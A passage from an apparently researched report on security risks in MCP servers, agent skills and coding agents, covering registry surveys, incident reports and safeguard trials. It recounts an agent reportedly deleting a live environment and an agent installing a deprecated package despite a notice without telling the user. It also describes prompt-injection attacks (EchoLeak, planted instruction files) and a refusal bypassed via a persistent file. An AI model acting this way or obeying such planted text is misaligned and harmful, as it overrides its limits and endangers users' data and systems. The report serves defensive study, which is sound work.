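Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, surveyed the whole official MCP registry as it stood in August 2026. The registry's public interface returned 21,643 servers in 72,606 versions. Of these servers, 17,190 named a GitHub repository that Kraishan could look up, and 14,353 of those still had code to download. The percentages for security flaws cover only these 14,353 servers, which leaves out a third of the registry, including servers whose publishers keep the code private.

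A program searched the code for 31 text patterns, such as a caller's login token being passed on to another service. A pattern can't show whether a suspicious line ever does harm, so Kraishan checked 42 findings of each type by hand and scaled the counts down:

corrected share = (servers flagged / servers scanned) × (real findings / findings checked)

For example, the program flagged 152 servers (1.06%) for command injection, a flaw that lets outside text run commands on the server's computer. Kraishan checked 42 of the findings and only seven were real, so the corrected share is 0.18%.

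| Problem | Servers flagged | Share of the 14,353 scanned | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to callers without proper authentication | 1,373 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 191 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Over-broad permissions | 127 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
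| Passes a caller's credentials on | 98 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | 0 | 0% | – |

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for problems that the program missed. Kraishan read 120 of the about 244,000 files without findings and discovered two real problems, both involving credentials passed on to another service. If the 120 were typical, roughly 4,000 of the files without findings would contain such a problem, although the program flagged only 98 servers for it. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the 0.54% in the table could be far too low.

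Popularity doesn't help much in choosing a safe server. A server's number of GitHub stars was almost unrelated to its number of findings. Even in the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had a serious finding before correction, compared with 11.1% of all scanned servers.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from several registries in mid-2025. They chose large registries that let visitors list every server and let outsiders submit their own. According to Kraishan, they identified 833 vulnerable servers (about 1.2%), while Hasan and colleagues reported vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. Kraishan warns that differences between scanners may affect such rates as much as differences between servers.

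Internet scans can also find servers, whether or not a registry lists them. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026. Eight days later, the count was above 21,000. Censys had started scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from finding servers that were already online. Scans miss servers that run only on a user's own computer.

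### Poisoned descriptions

Kraishan's program found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions among 14,353 servers, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share of servers with such instructions at about 0.03%. However, the program could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it downloaded. Counting only those 4,238 would raise the limit to about 0.09%.

Even that limit covers only obvious poisoning, because text patterns can miss disguised instructions. Kraishan had no positive findings to check, so the study doesn't establish how well the patterns detect real attacks. A remote server can also send the agent descriptions that differ from those in its public code.

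Between July and October 2026, the security vendor OX Security analysed 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Among the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 16% ran code during installation or import, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

These percentages are shares of the servers OX had already flagged as suspicious, and the article doesn't give the number flagged. If OX flagged one MCP server in 1,000, the 22% would amount to 0.022% of all servers, which is compatible with Kraishan's finding of zero. If OX flagged one in ten, it would amount to 2.2%, and the two studies would disagree sharply.

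OX could identify the source code's owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, so outsiders couldn't verify which code was running. The article leaves unclear whether both MCP percentages refer to all the MCP servers in the study or only to the flagged ones, so they can't be used as estimates for an ordinary server in a registry.

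### Malicious from the first version

OX also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. OX doesn't state the denominator, but the figure makes sense only as a share of the servers it judged malicious. In those cases, a client that compares each new description with the approved one would treat the malicious version as normal. If the 82% is right, comparing versions could reveal at most the other 18%.

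The first version OX observed may not be the first one the publisher released. The study began in July, so a server that was harmless in the spring and became malicious in June would count towards the 82%. The share that was malicious from the first release could therefore be smaller.

The figure also counts malicious servers rather than the people they harmed. A server that turns malicious after a year already has users, while one that is malicious from the start has to attract them. The courier's server would already have the shop as a user if someone took it over after approval. The shop therefore needs to inspect the server before approving it and compare versions afterwards.

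OX has a commercial interest in these results because it sells software security. Infosecurity Magazine's account mentions no public dataset, and no independent team appears to have replicated the study.

### How often servers change

Comparing versions also produces false alarms, since honest publishers change their servers too. Kraishan examined the 8,900 servers with more than one published version and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. For 40.6% of the 8,900, the change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Servers with silent changes make up about 17% of all 21,643 servers. Silent changes include corrected spelling mistakes, because any edit to the description counts.

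A more serious change affected 370 of the 8,900 servers (4.2%), whose web addresses moved to a different host while their names in the registry stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these were ordinary moves, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a move from a takeover.

Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious security finding. Less careful development may explain both the changes and the flaws. If so, a history of silent changes would be a warning sign that anyone could check in the registry without access to the code.

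Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured the speed of change from 120 snapshots of the official registry, taken over 89 days. In the median interval, 1.47% of records changed per day. If every record were equally likely to change, the share that changed at least once in 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The measured share was 11.9%. About three quarters of the servers that Bharti observed for long enough never changed. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes.

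Within 30 days, 3.3% of descriptions changed. A shop that uses 20 typical servers would therefore see two or three records change a month, and on average less than one description. That seems few enough for an employee to review. Bharti runs a scanner for registry descriptions and so also has an interest in the results, but the data and code are public. A second version of the paper corrected five claims in the first.

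The descriptions in Bharti's study summarize a server in at most 100 characters. The model reads the longer descriptions of individual tools, which the official registry doesn't store. Neither survey can therefore measure how often tool descriptions change, and neither measures their quality. Kraishan extracted 69,027 tool definitions but searched them only for hidden instructions, so the result can't show how many are as incomplete as the stock-price description that He and colleagues rewrote for their benchmark.

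### Changes below the version number

A server can run new code even when its version number, description and address stay the same. James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight observed this with a server that an administrator had fixed at one exact release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the packages a program needs. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026), 23 of its 69 packages changed, including the one for cryptography. The launcher had fixed the server's version but downloaded its dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the installation.

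Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. The recommended installation for 23 of them (66%) could fetch new dependencies from a public registry, in some cases at every launch. Kraishan flagged 3% of scanned servers for dependencies without a fixed version. The two figures measure different things, since Kraishan checked a project's list of packages for missing version limits, while Corelight checked what the installation command would download.

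The 35 servers are not a random sample, and Corelight sells security products. Lagermann also told Help Net Security that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one server with this problem, but the article doesn't give the number of administrators.

### Dead servers and their addresses

OX's other study, which found the dead hostnames mentioned earlier, covers 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers. Its percentages refer to the 5,095 distinct hostnames behind them, because several servers can share a host. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article that OX's research team lead contributed to The Hacker News, puts the share of dead hostnames at 2.3%, or about 117. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

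Another 0.45% of hostnames, about 23, sent traffic through services that people often use to expose a program on a personal computer to the internet. Such a server may go offline when its owner closes the laptop. OX also found that 15.6% of hostnames resolved outside the United States. This isn't a security flaw, but it may matter for data protection rules. A European company might be more concerned about the other 84.4%.

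Accounts of the study differ on where the servers came from. OX Security's article mentions five registries, while Infosecurity Magazine names three: the official MCP registry, GitHub's and Cline's. OX offers a full report for download, but its article doesn't mention a public dataset, and nobody appears to have replicated the results. The article claims that MCP marketplaces do no vetting, but in an earlier OX test, GitHub's managed registry blocked a malicious server that nine of 11 marketplaces accepted without review.

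A hostname can resolve even if the server doesn't work, so 2.3% is a minimum for dead hosts in this sample. Missing source code is more common. In Kraishan's survey, 14.8% of the servers that named a GitHub repository (2,548 of 17,190) pointed to one that no longer existed or was no longer public. Some of these servers may still run, but outsiders can't inspect their code.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, examined 8,401 valid projects from six marketplaces and classified more than half of projects as low-value or abandoned. The official registry looks more active, at least among servers with available code. The median repository there was last updated 16 days before Kraishan's survey. But the registry's median server had only one star, so recent updates don't mean that anyone uses a server.

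### Abandoned tools that models still install

An abandoned server does little harm if nobody installs it, but coding agents sometimes install one without checking a registry. An agent asked to set up a connection to GitHub, for example, may write the name of a package that was common in the model's training data. Rebuilding an index can't correct this stale information because it is in the model itself.

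Glow Labs, a security vendor's research group, reported such cases in November 2026 after studying transcripts of real coding sessions. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, the package name appeared to come from the model's training data in 98% of the sessions. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

The sample contained only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, meaning one that its maintainers advise people to stop using. The 98% therefore describes where the names of those servers came from. The study doesn't report how often agents choose deprecated servers, and the 98% is compatible with a rate of one installation in 10,000 or one in two.

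The pattern appeared in several coding agents and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In one session, the agent checked the package on npm and received a deprecation notice, but installed the package anyway without telling the user. This resembles the experiments in which models retrieved a newer fact and still acted on the old one.

Many of the packages were example servers that Anthropic had published. Their maintainers archived the repository in May 2025 and no longer fix security flaws. Glow Labs found four serious flaws, including one in a browser server that could let a prompt injection run any program on the user's computer. Glow Labs had seen no real attacks using these flaws.

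The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Some of these are probably repeated downloads by automated systems, so the number of users is unknown. The packages are also hard to withdraw, because npm lets owners remove a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, has one owner and no other public package depends on it. The old GitHub server did not qualify, with 185,239 downloads in a week and six owners.

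Glow has an interest in the problem because it sells security software, and one of the four remedies its researcher proposes is for security companies to check agents' commands before they run. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of sessions or mention public transcripts. Nobody appears to have replicated the finding. Anyone can check the package downloads and the archived repository, but the 98% figure comes from Glow's own reading of the transcripts.

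### Credentials and permissions

Many MCP servers need a credential for another service, such as a key for a payment provider. Astrix, a security vendor, found that about 88% of servers required credentials, 53% relied on long-lived keys and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. It also found that 79% of the keys reached the server through plain environment variables, which other programs on the computer may be able to read.

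The first figure is a share of 5,200 open-source implementations, according to *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026), an article on an API company's website. The 53% and 8.5% seem to be shares of the same total, although neither account makes clear whether they cover only the servers that need credentials. Astrix released a free tool for handling such keys along with the study.

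These figures describe a risky design and don't mean that half the servers have leaked a key. Kraishan's corrected figure for careless handling of secrets was 0.26% of scanned servers. That scan looked for signs of mishandling in the code, such as a hardcoded secret, so it would usually not count a long-lived key that the user supplies separately.

A server can also fail to check who is calling it. Doerrfeld cites an analysis by Bloomberry in which nearly 40% of 1,400 MCP servers required no authentication, whereas Kraishan's corrected figure for open servers was 6.8%. Kraishan's patterns match particular lines that leave a server open, such as one that switches authentication off, and may miss a server that never had authentication. Open access may be harmless on a server that only reports the weather, but on one that can issue refunds, it would let strangers spend the shop's money without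 involving the agent.

Excessive permissions are harder to count, because a researcher has to know what each tool needs to do its job. Noma Security, another vendor, analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight risky capabilities. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that a quarter of the servers exposed agents to code execution, but doesn't give the exact number of servers. Half of the servers that could communicate externally also handled both untrusted input and sensitive data. These three capabilities together let an outsider extract customer records.

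But some risky capabilities are necessary. `issue_refund`, for example, is meant to change financial records. Kraishan looked for code that requested overly broad access, and only ten of the 42 findings checked by hand were real. An automated scan can list a tool's capabilities, but the shop has to decide which ones its agent needs.

### Malicious skills

Public marketplaces now also offer written skills for agents. A skill can contain scripts, but its instructions alone may be enough to make an agent misuse its tools. In OX's study of 542,207 components, 26% of the flagged skills contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code during installation. OX also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills, apparently counting only the flagged ones.

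Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *Context Matters* (2026) reports the results of marketplaces' own automatic scans, including ClawHub's, which distributes skills for the agent OpenClaw. The security vendor Snyk counted both skills with any security flaw and skills with a critical one. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure for malicious skills planted in ClawHub. For *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers examined every skill their program flagged. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counts only skills whose malicious behaviour its researchers confirmed.

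| Source | Skills covered | What it counts | Share of skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context Matters* | All on ClawHub | Suspicious, by the marketplace's own scan | 46.8% |
| *Context Matters* | All on SkillsDirectory | Suspicious, by the marketplace's own scan | 6% |
| Snyk | About 3,980 | Any security flaw | 36.8% |
| Snyk | About 3,980 | At least one critical flaw | 13.4% |
| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | All on ClawHub at the time | Malicious | About 20% |
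| *MalSkills* | About 150,000, from seven registries | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by behaviour | 0.16% |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers count. Snyk's survey counts an exposed password as a critical flaw, though the skill's author may have meant no harm. Automatic scans also raise false alarms. In *MalSkills*, the researchers confirmed 400 of the 620 skills their program flagged, so about a third of the flags were wrong. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and found that many of the flagged ones were openly labelled as attack tools, some of them for security testing. The researchers identified 82 skills that hid a malicious purpose behind a useful function, but they checked only a sample of the flagged skills.

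Cisco counted malicious skills, so a looser definition can't explain its 20% figure. The roughly 800 planted skills made up a fifth of ClawHub because the marketplace had only about 4,000 skills at the time. A few attackers can dominate such a count by uploading many variants. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced the pattern to a few large campaigns. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributed 54.1% of the malicious activity it found to a single actor. The share of malicious skills in a marketplace can therefore jump within days, and an average over several marketplaces may badly misstate the risk in any one of them.

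The confirmed counts are probably too low. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but there wasn't time to review everything its detectors had flagged. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) acknowledges that marketplaces had also removed some malicious skills before it collected its sample of 31,132. The platforms removed all 157 skills identified in *Do Not Mention This to the User* after they were reported, so a later survey of the same marketplaces would not find them, even though copies could still be on the computers of people who installed them.

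## Incident reports from deployed agents

Unlike attack experiments, incident reports provide evidence about agents in real use. Their quality varies because most come from a company whose product failed or from a firm that sells protection. Some reports describe actual harm, while others describe a weakness that researchers found before anyone was known to have exploited it.

| Case | What the agent read or called | Known harm |
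|---|---|---|
| Amazon's wiki, 2026 | An outdated internal page | An outage on the retail site, extent not stated |
| Kiro, 2025 | Tools for changing a live system | One cloud service interrupted, reportedly for 13 hours |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | A hostile email | None known; researchers demonstrated the weakness |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | An email tool that secretly copied messages | Copied emails, number unknown |
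| Planted instruction file, 2026 | A text file in the Downloads folder | None known; security software blocked the installation |
| MCP's local connection, 2026 | A command that starts a tool server | None known; researchers ran commands on live services |

### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week in March 2026. The Financial Times counted four serious incidents, including one that left shoppers unable to check out, access their accounts or see product prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the press reports and Amazon's response. Amazon said in a statement that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

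The tool only gave advice, and a person with permission to act decided to follow it, so this isn't a case of an agent acting on stale information by itself. It does show that an outdated document can cause trouble even when a person makes the final decision. The word "inferred" suggests that the wiki may not have stated the advice explicitly, so the tool could have added its own error to an outdated page.

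Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. That explains the size of the outage, but the bad advice helps explain why the engineer made the error.

The press reports suggest a larger role for AI. The Financial Times reported that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, and that the reference was deleted before staff were due to discuss it. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools and said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

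These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an engineer takes an AI tool's advice and then writes the code herself, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon's count of one also covers only the recent incidents, while the deleted reference covered several months. How much AI contributed to the longer pattern remains in dispute, and outsiders would need the incident records to settle that.

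The harm from the wiki advice is also unclear. Amazon doesn't say which outage involved the advice, so its statement isn't evidence that the wiki caused the six-hour outage.

In another case, agents themselves acted on outdated documentation. Some websites publish text files for AI agents, which may name software packages to install. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a study of 6,214 domains of large companies and defence contractors. On 120 of them, these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Some of the names may have been typos or made up, and others may have belonged to projects that had since been renamed or closed.

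The researchers registered some of the names and published harmless packages that sent a report when installed. The first report came within an hour from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The test demonstrated a weakness on real networks. It resembles the experiments on stale facts, except that the agents could install software as well as give a wrong answer.

### The Kiro interruption

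In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Deleting and recreating a live system is a wrong action even if every tool call runs correctly, although the same calls can be a sensible way to repair a test system that nobody is using.

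The agent reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator. Landymore writes in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* that the Financial Times' sources also said the engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, which is usually required. Amazon replied that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

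Amazon blamed user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the event had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. The Decoder reported that the region was in mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and afterwards it began requiring peer review for access to live systems. That change is consistent with the sources' claim that nobody else had to approve the changes that led to the interruption.

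Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both explanations can be true, since the role allowed the deletion and the agent may still have chosen it. Amazon also argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This is right about the permissions, because a person or script with that role could also have deleted the environment. But an overly broad role is a greater risk when an agent holds it, because an agent, unlike a script, may choose a deletion that nobody planned.

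Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. An outsider would need error rates for similar work done with and without the tools to check this.

The two sides also disagree about a second event. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times of at least two outages, describing them as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon initially blamed user error "in both instances" and said the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements are consistent if the second event happened but did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

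### EchoLeak

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. Microsoft finished fixing the weakness in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an attack that began with an email on a subject an employee might later ask Copilot about, such as taking leave. When the employee asked, Copilot's search could retrieve the email. Copilot then followed the instructions in it and sent private information to the attacker. Copilot was a confused deputy, since it could read material that the attacker could not.

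According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the chat history and files that Copilot had fetched. Aim Labs calls it a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. The attack still worked only if she asked a question that made the search return the email, though an email about a common subject would have a good chance of coming up.

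Microsoft already filtered for prompt injection and restricted links and images in Copilot's answers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses how the attack combined bypasses for several of these defences. A company therefore can't multiply the failure rates of its defences as if they were independent, because an attacker can design one message to get past all of them.

Microsoft rated the weakness critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The rating reflects how much damage an attack could do, but Aim Labs reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that it worked on a widely used product, although the only known attacks were the researchers' own.

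Aim Labs also thinks organisations using Copilot's default settings were very likely at risk before the fix. It sells protection against this type of attack, but Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and fixed it, which supports Aim Labs' central claim.

### postmark-mcp

Companies use the Postmark service to send emails from their software. In September 2025, someone published an npm package called `postmark-mcp` that posed as Postmark's MCP server. It let an agent send emails as expected, but from version 1.0.16 onwards it also sent a hidden copy of each one to an outside address, according to Koi, the security company that discovered it. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. It also said the attack had not affected its own service.

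A person chose to install the package, and the agent used it with permission to send email. The model called the right tool with the right arguments and received confirmation that the email was sent. The copying happened in the server's code, which was not part of the model's input. Unlike tool poisoning, this attack didn't need to influence the model, so a more careful model would not have prevented it.

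Koi found that the hostile version differed from the previous one by a single line of code. A client that compared tool descriptions would therefore have found no change, but comparing the code could have revealed the difference. A user who installs a package directly from npm also bypasses the official MCP registry's check on publishers' names.

Koi stresses that the package had worked properly for 15 versions, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the publisher produced all the clean versions in only about two days, so a long list of versions is poor evidence that a tool has been safe for a long time.

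OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package copied emails from version 1.0.16 onwards. How many people lost emails is much less certain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as one organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.20 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day

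1,500 × 0.20 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Koi calls this a guess, and repeat downloads may inflate the starting figure. If only 2% of downloads were in active use, the range would be 300 to 1,500 emails a day. If the package first appeared on 15 September, the weekly figure also can't be based on much data, because OSV published its entry on 26 September.

After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without explanation. Installed copies could keep working, so users had to remove them from their own computers.

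Impersonation of MCP servers has continued. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package that posed as the official MCP server for Postgres, a widely used database. The package sent out the computer's name on installation, without an agent having to call a tool.

### A planted file that adds a tool

Many coding agents start work in a folder by reading a text file of instructions, which developers use to explain how a project works. In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors agents for its customers, reported finding a hostile instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The customer's agent followed the instructions and tried to install a malicious npm package, but Forever's software stopped it, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

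Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. Browsers can save files there without asking the user, and the researchers assume that this one came from a compromised website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Their experiments show only that a website could have planted it.

Forever then tested the file on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it added a tool server to its own settings and then installed the package. This worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless substitute for the package, and the researchers ran the real malware only once, on an isolated virtual machine.

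The change applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session loaded the attacker's server, even in other folders, as Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains. In the memory experiments, planted text usually had to come up in a search before it could affect a later session. A tool server in the agent's settings loads without a search, and it can remain after the user deletes the file that added it.

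Codex uses such a file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. In this case, the user chose to trust that folder and run an agent in it, but no one had to approve the tool server separately.

The researchers also wrote a file for Anthropic's Claude Code, designed to redirect the agent's traffic and steal the user's login token. It worked about half the time. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) notes that the attack methods for the two agents differed, so comparing the 90% and 50% success rates isn't a fair way to judge which agent is safer, although the researchers found Claude much harder to fool.

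About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, so the habit is common among companies that pay to have their agents monitored. The figure doesn't show how many of these customers have a hostile file there, and Forever describes only one such case.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to repair, because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as designed, but vendors could change the design to require a person's approval before an agent adds a tool server. Claude Code already normally asks the user before it makes the kind of settings change used in the researchers' attack.

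An instruction file can also help an attacker who is the agent's own user. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* describes a case reported by the security company Check Point, in which one person used Claude Code to break into systems at nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first. The attacker then put instructions in a file that all later sessions loaded automatically, and the agent ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

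### The dispute over MCP's local connection

An MCP client can connect to a server on the internet or start one on its own computer. To start a local server, which it connects to over STDIO, the client runs a command stored in its settings. Anyone who can change that command can make the computer run a different program.

In April 2026, OX Security reported that this design had put many products at risk. Its researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an agent that let users set up their own local MCP server. The service ran whatever command a user supplied, even one that didn't start an MCP server. OX traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

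OX says it ran commands on live services belonging to six companies. It made more than 30 private reports to developers, which led to ten vulnerability records rated high or critical. It also estimates that up to 200,000 servers could be at risk, a figure that covers possible targets rather than actual break-ins.

Anthropic and LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher used to connect to MCP, called this "expected behavior". Anthropic said it was not a valid vulnerability, because changing the settings file "requires explicit user permission". It later updated its security policy to recommend caution with local connections and made developers responsible for securing their own code. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix the same weakness.

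Anthropic's argument is strongest when a developer sets up a server on her own computer, because she chooses the program, owns the machine, and makes the connection in order to start a program. The argument is much weaker for a public service like the ones OX tested, where the user who supplies the command may be an attacker and the computer belongs to somebody else. In that case, the attacker's permission to run the command doesn't protect the computer's owner.

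Permission checks can also fail on a developer's own computer. Check Point found a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a project file start an MCP server without warning the user. Users may also accept warnings out of habit. A researcher from Forever argued this about a similar prompt in Help Net Security's article *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026).

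OX's evidence shows that several developers had exposed the connection to users unsafely. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic should change the protocol or the developers should restrict the commands they accept. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggests a fix would be hard to make without breaking functionality. The vulnerability records suggest that a warning in the documentation would not be enough, because the same unsafe pattern had reached many products.

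### From single cases to frequency

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular path to harm exists, even if it never happens again. The `postmark-mcp` case showed that a working email tool can be unsafe, and EchoLeak showed that an unread email can do harm through an assistant that searches the inbox.

Cases can't show how common the harm is, because the number of published cases depends on more than the number of incidents:

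published cases = incidents × share noticed × share of those published

If people noticed one incident in ten and published one in ten of those, six published cases would correspond to about 600 incidents. If both shares were one in 100, they would correspond to 60,000. Nobody knows the real shares for agents. Even with a complete count of incidents, calculating a rate would require the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they had carried out.

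Attacks are probably also more likely to be reported than ordinary errors. A malicious package leaves code that others can inspect, public databases exist to record it, and security companies have a commercial reason to look for it and publicise it. But if the shop's agent refunds $120 under an old policy, the payment looks valid in the log and the customer has no reason to complain. Amazon described its outdated wiki only after journalists had reported on the outages. Stale information could therefore cause far more wrong actions than attacks do, even though attacks account for most of the published cases.

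## Trials of safeguards

Developers can add safeguards when they choose tools from a registry, when the agent saves or recalls a memory, and when it calls a tool. A trial needs to measure the useful work lost as well as the harm prevented. If it measured only the harm prevented, the best safeguard would be a monitor that refuses every call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) points out that such a monitor is perfectly secure but useless. A good trial also lets the attacker adapt to the safeguard, which many trials fail to do.

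### At the registry

Researchers have surveyed registries far more often than they have tested safeguards for them, so the arguments for most of these safeguards are based on how past incidents happened.

A publisher check makes it hard to publish a server under someone else's name. It places little burden on honest publishers, but it helps only people who install through a registry that enforces it. It also doesn't stop a publisher from releasing a server under their own name and adding malicious code later.

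A private list of approved tools restricts an agent to servers that an employee has inspected. Software outside the model has to enforce the list, since some coding agents have installed abandoned servers or added a hostile one to their own settings. The drawback is that the agent can't use a new tool until someone approves it. *APPA* (2026) counts coarse lists of this kind among the measures that make agents less useful.

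Pinning a version stops a server from changing without notice, provided the pin covers the server's dependencies as well as its own release. However, a pinned server misses security fixes until somebody updates it. Pinning doesn't prevent changes to remote servers, which run on the publisher's machines.

To require renewed approval when a tool's definition changes, the client can store a hash of the approved definition and withhold the tool if a later one doesn't match. The earlier cases suggest that this catches a rewritten description, but not hostile code behind an unchanged description or a tool that was malicious from the start. According to Huang and colleagues, Bhatt and colleagues propose strengthening tool definitions with OAuth to prevent impersonation and later changes.

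### Filters for planted text

Many developers screen incoming text with a filter built to detect prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on texts meant to poison an agent's memory. Some of these texts contained a visible command or trigger, or repeated a claim many times. Others were disguised as ordinary facts, records of past work or routine tasks.

| Filter | Planted texts detected | Harmless texts flagged | Explicit attacks detected | Disguised attacks detected |
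|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 42.5% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |

Adapting the filters to memory poisoning helped only a little. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 48%, but its false alarm rate rose to 5%. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its filter, got slightly worse.

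When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. Suppose the shop's agent reads 1,000 messages a day and one in 10,000 contains planted text. PromptArmor would flag about ten harmless messages a day and catch an attack about every 15 days, so an employee would review roughly 150 false alarms for each attack found. DataFilter would flag more than 500 harmless messages a day.

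Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap in detection between commands and false statements. With GPT-5.4 mini as the filter, PromptArmor's method detected 85% of their planted commands but only 6% of the texts that politely stated something false. A filter that looks for commands is likely to miss a letter that gives a false new address for a supplier, because the letter contains no command.

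### Rules for saving and recalling memories

A write policy decides what may enter memory, whether or not the text looks like an attack. Torres and colleagues tested three policies of increasing strictness. In the middle one, a language model rates each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on four points: how identifiable its origin is (o), how reliable it is (r), how useful it would be (u) and how much its type resembles an instruction (t). Code then calculates

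U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

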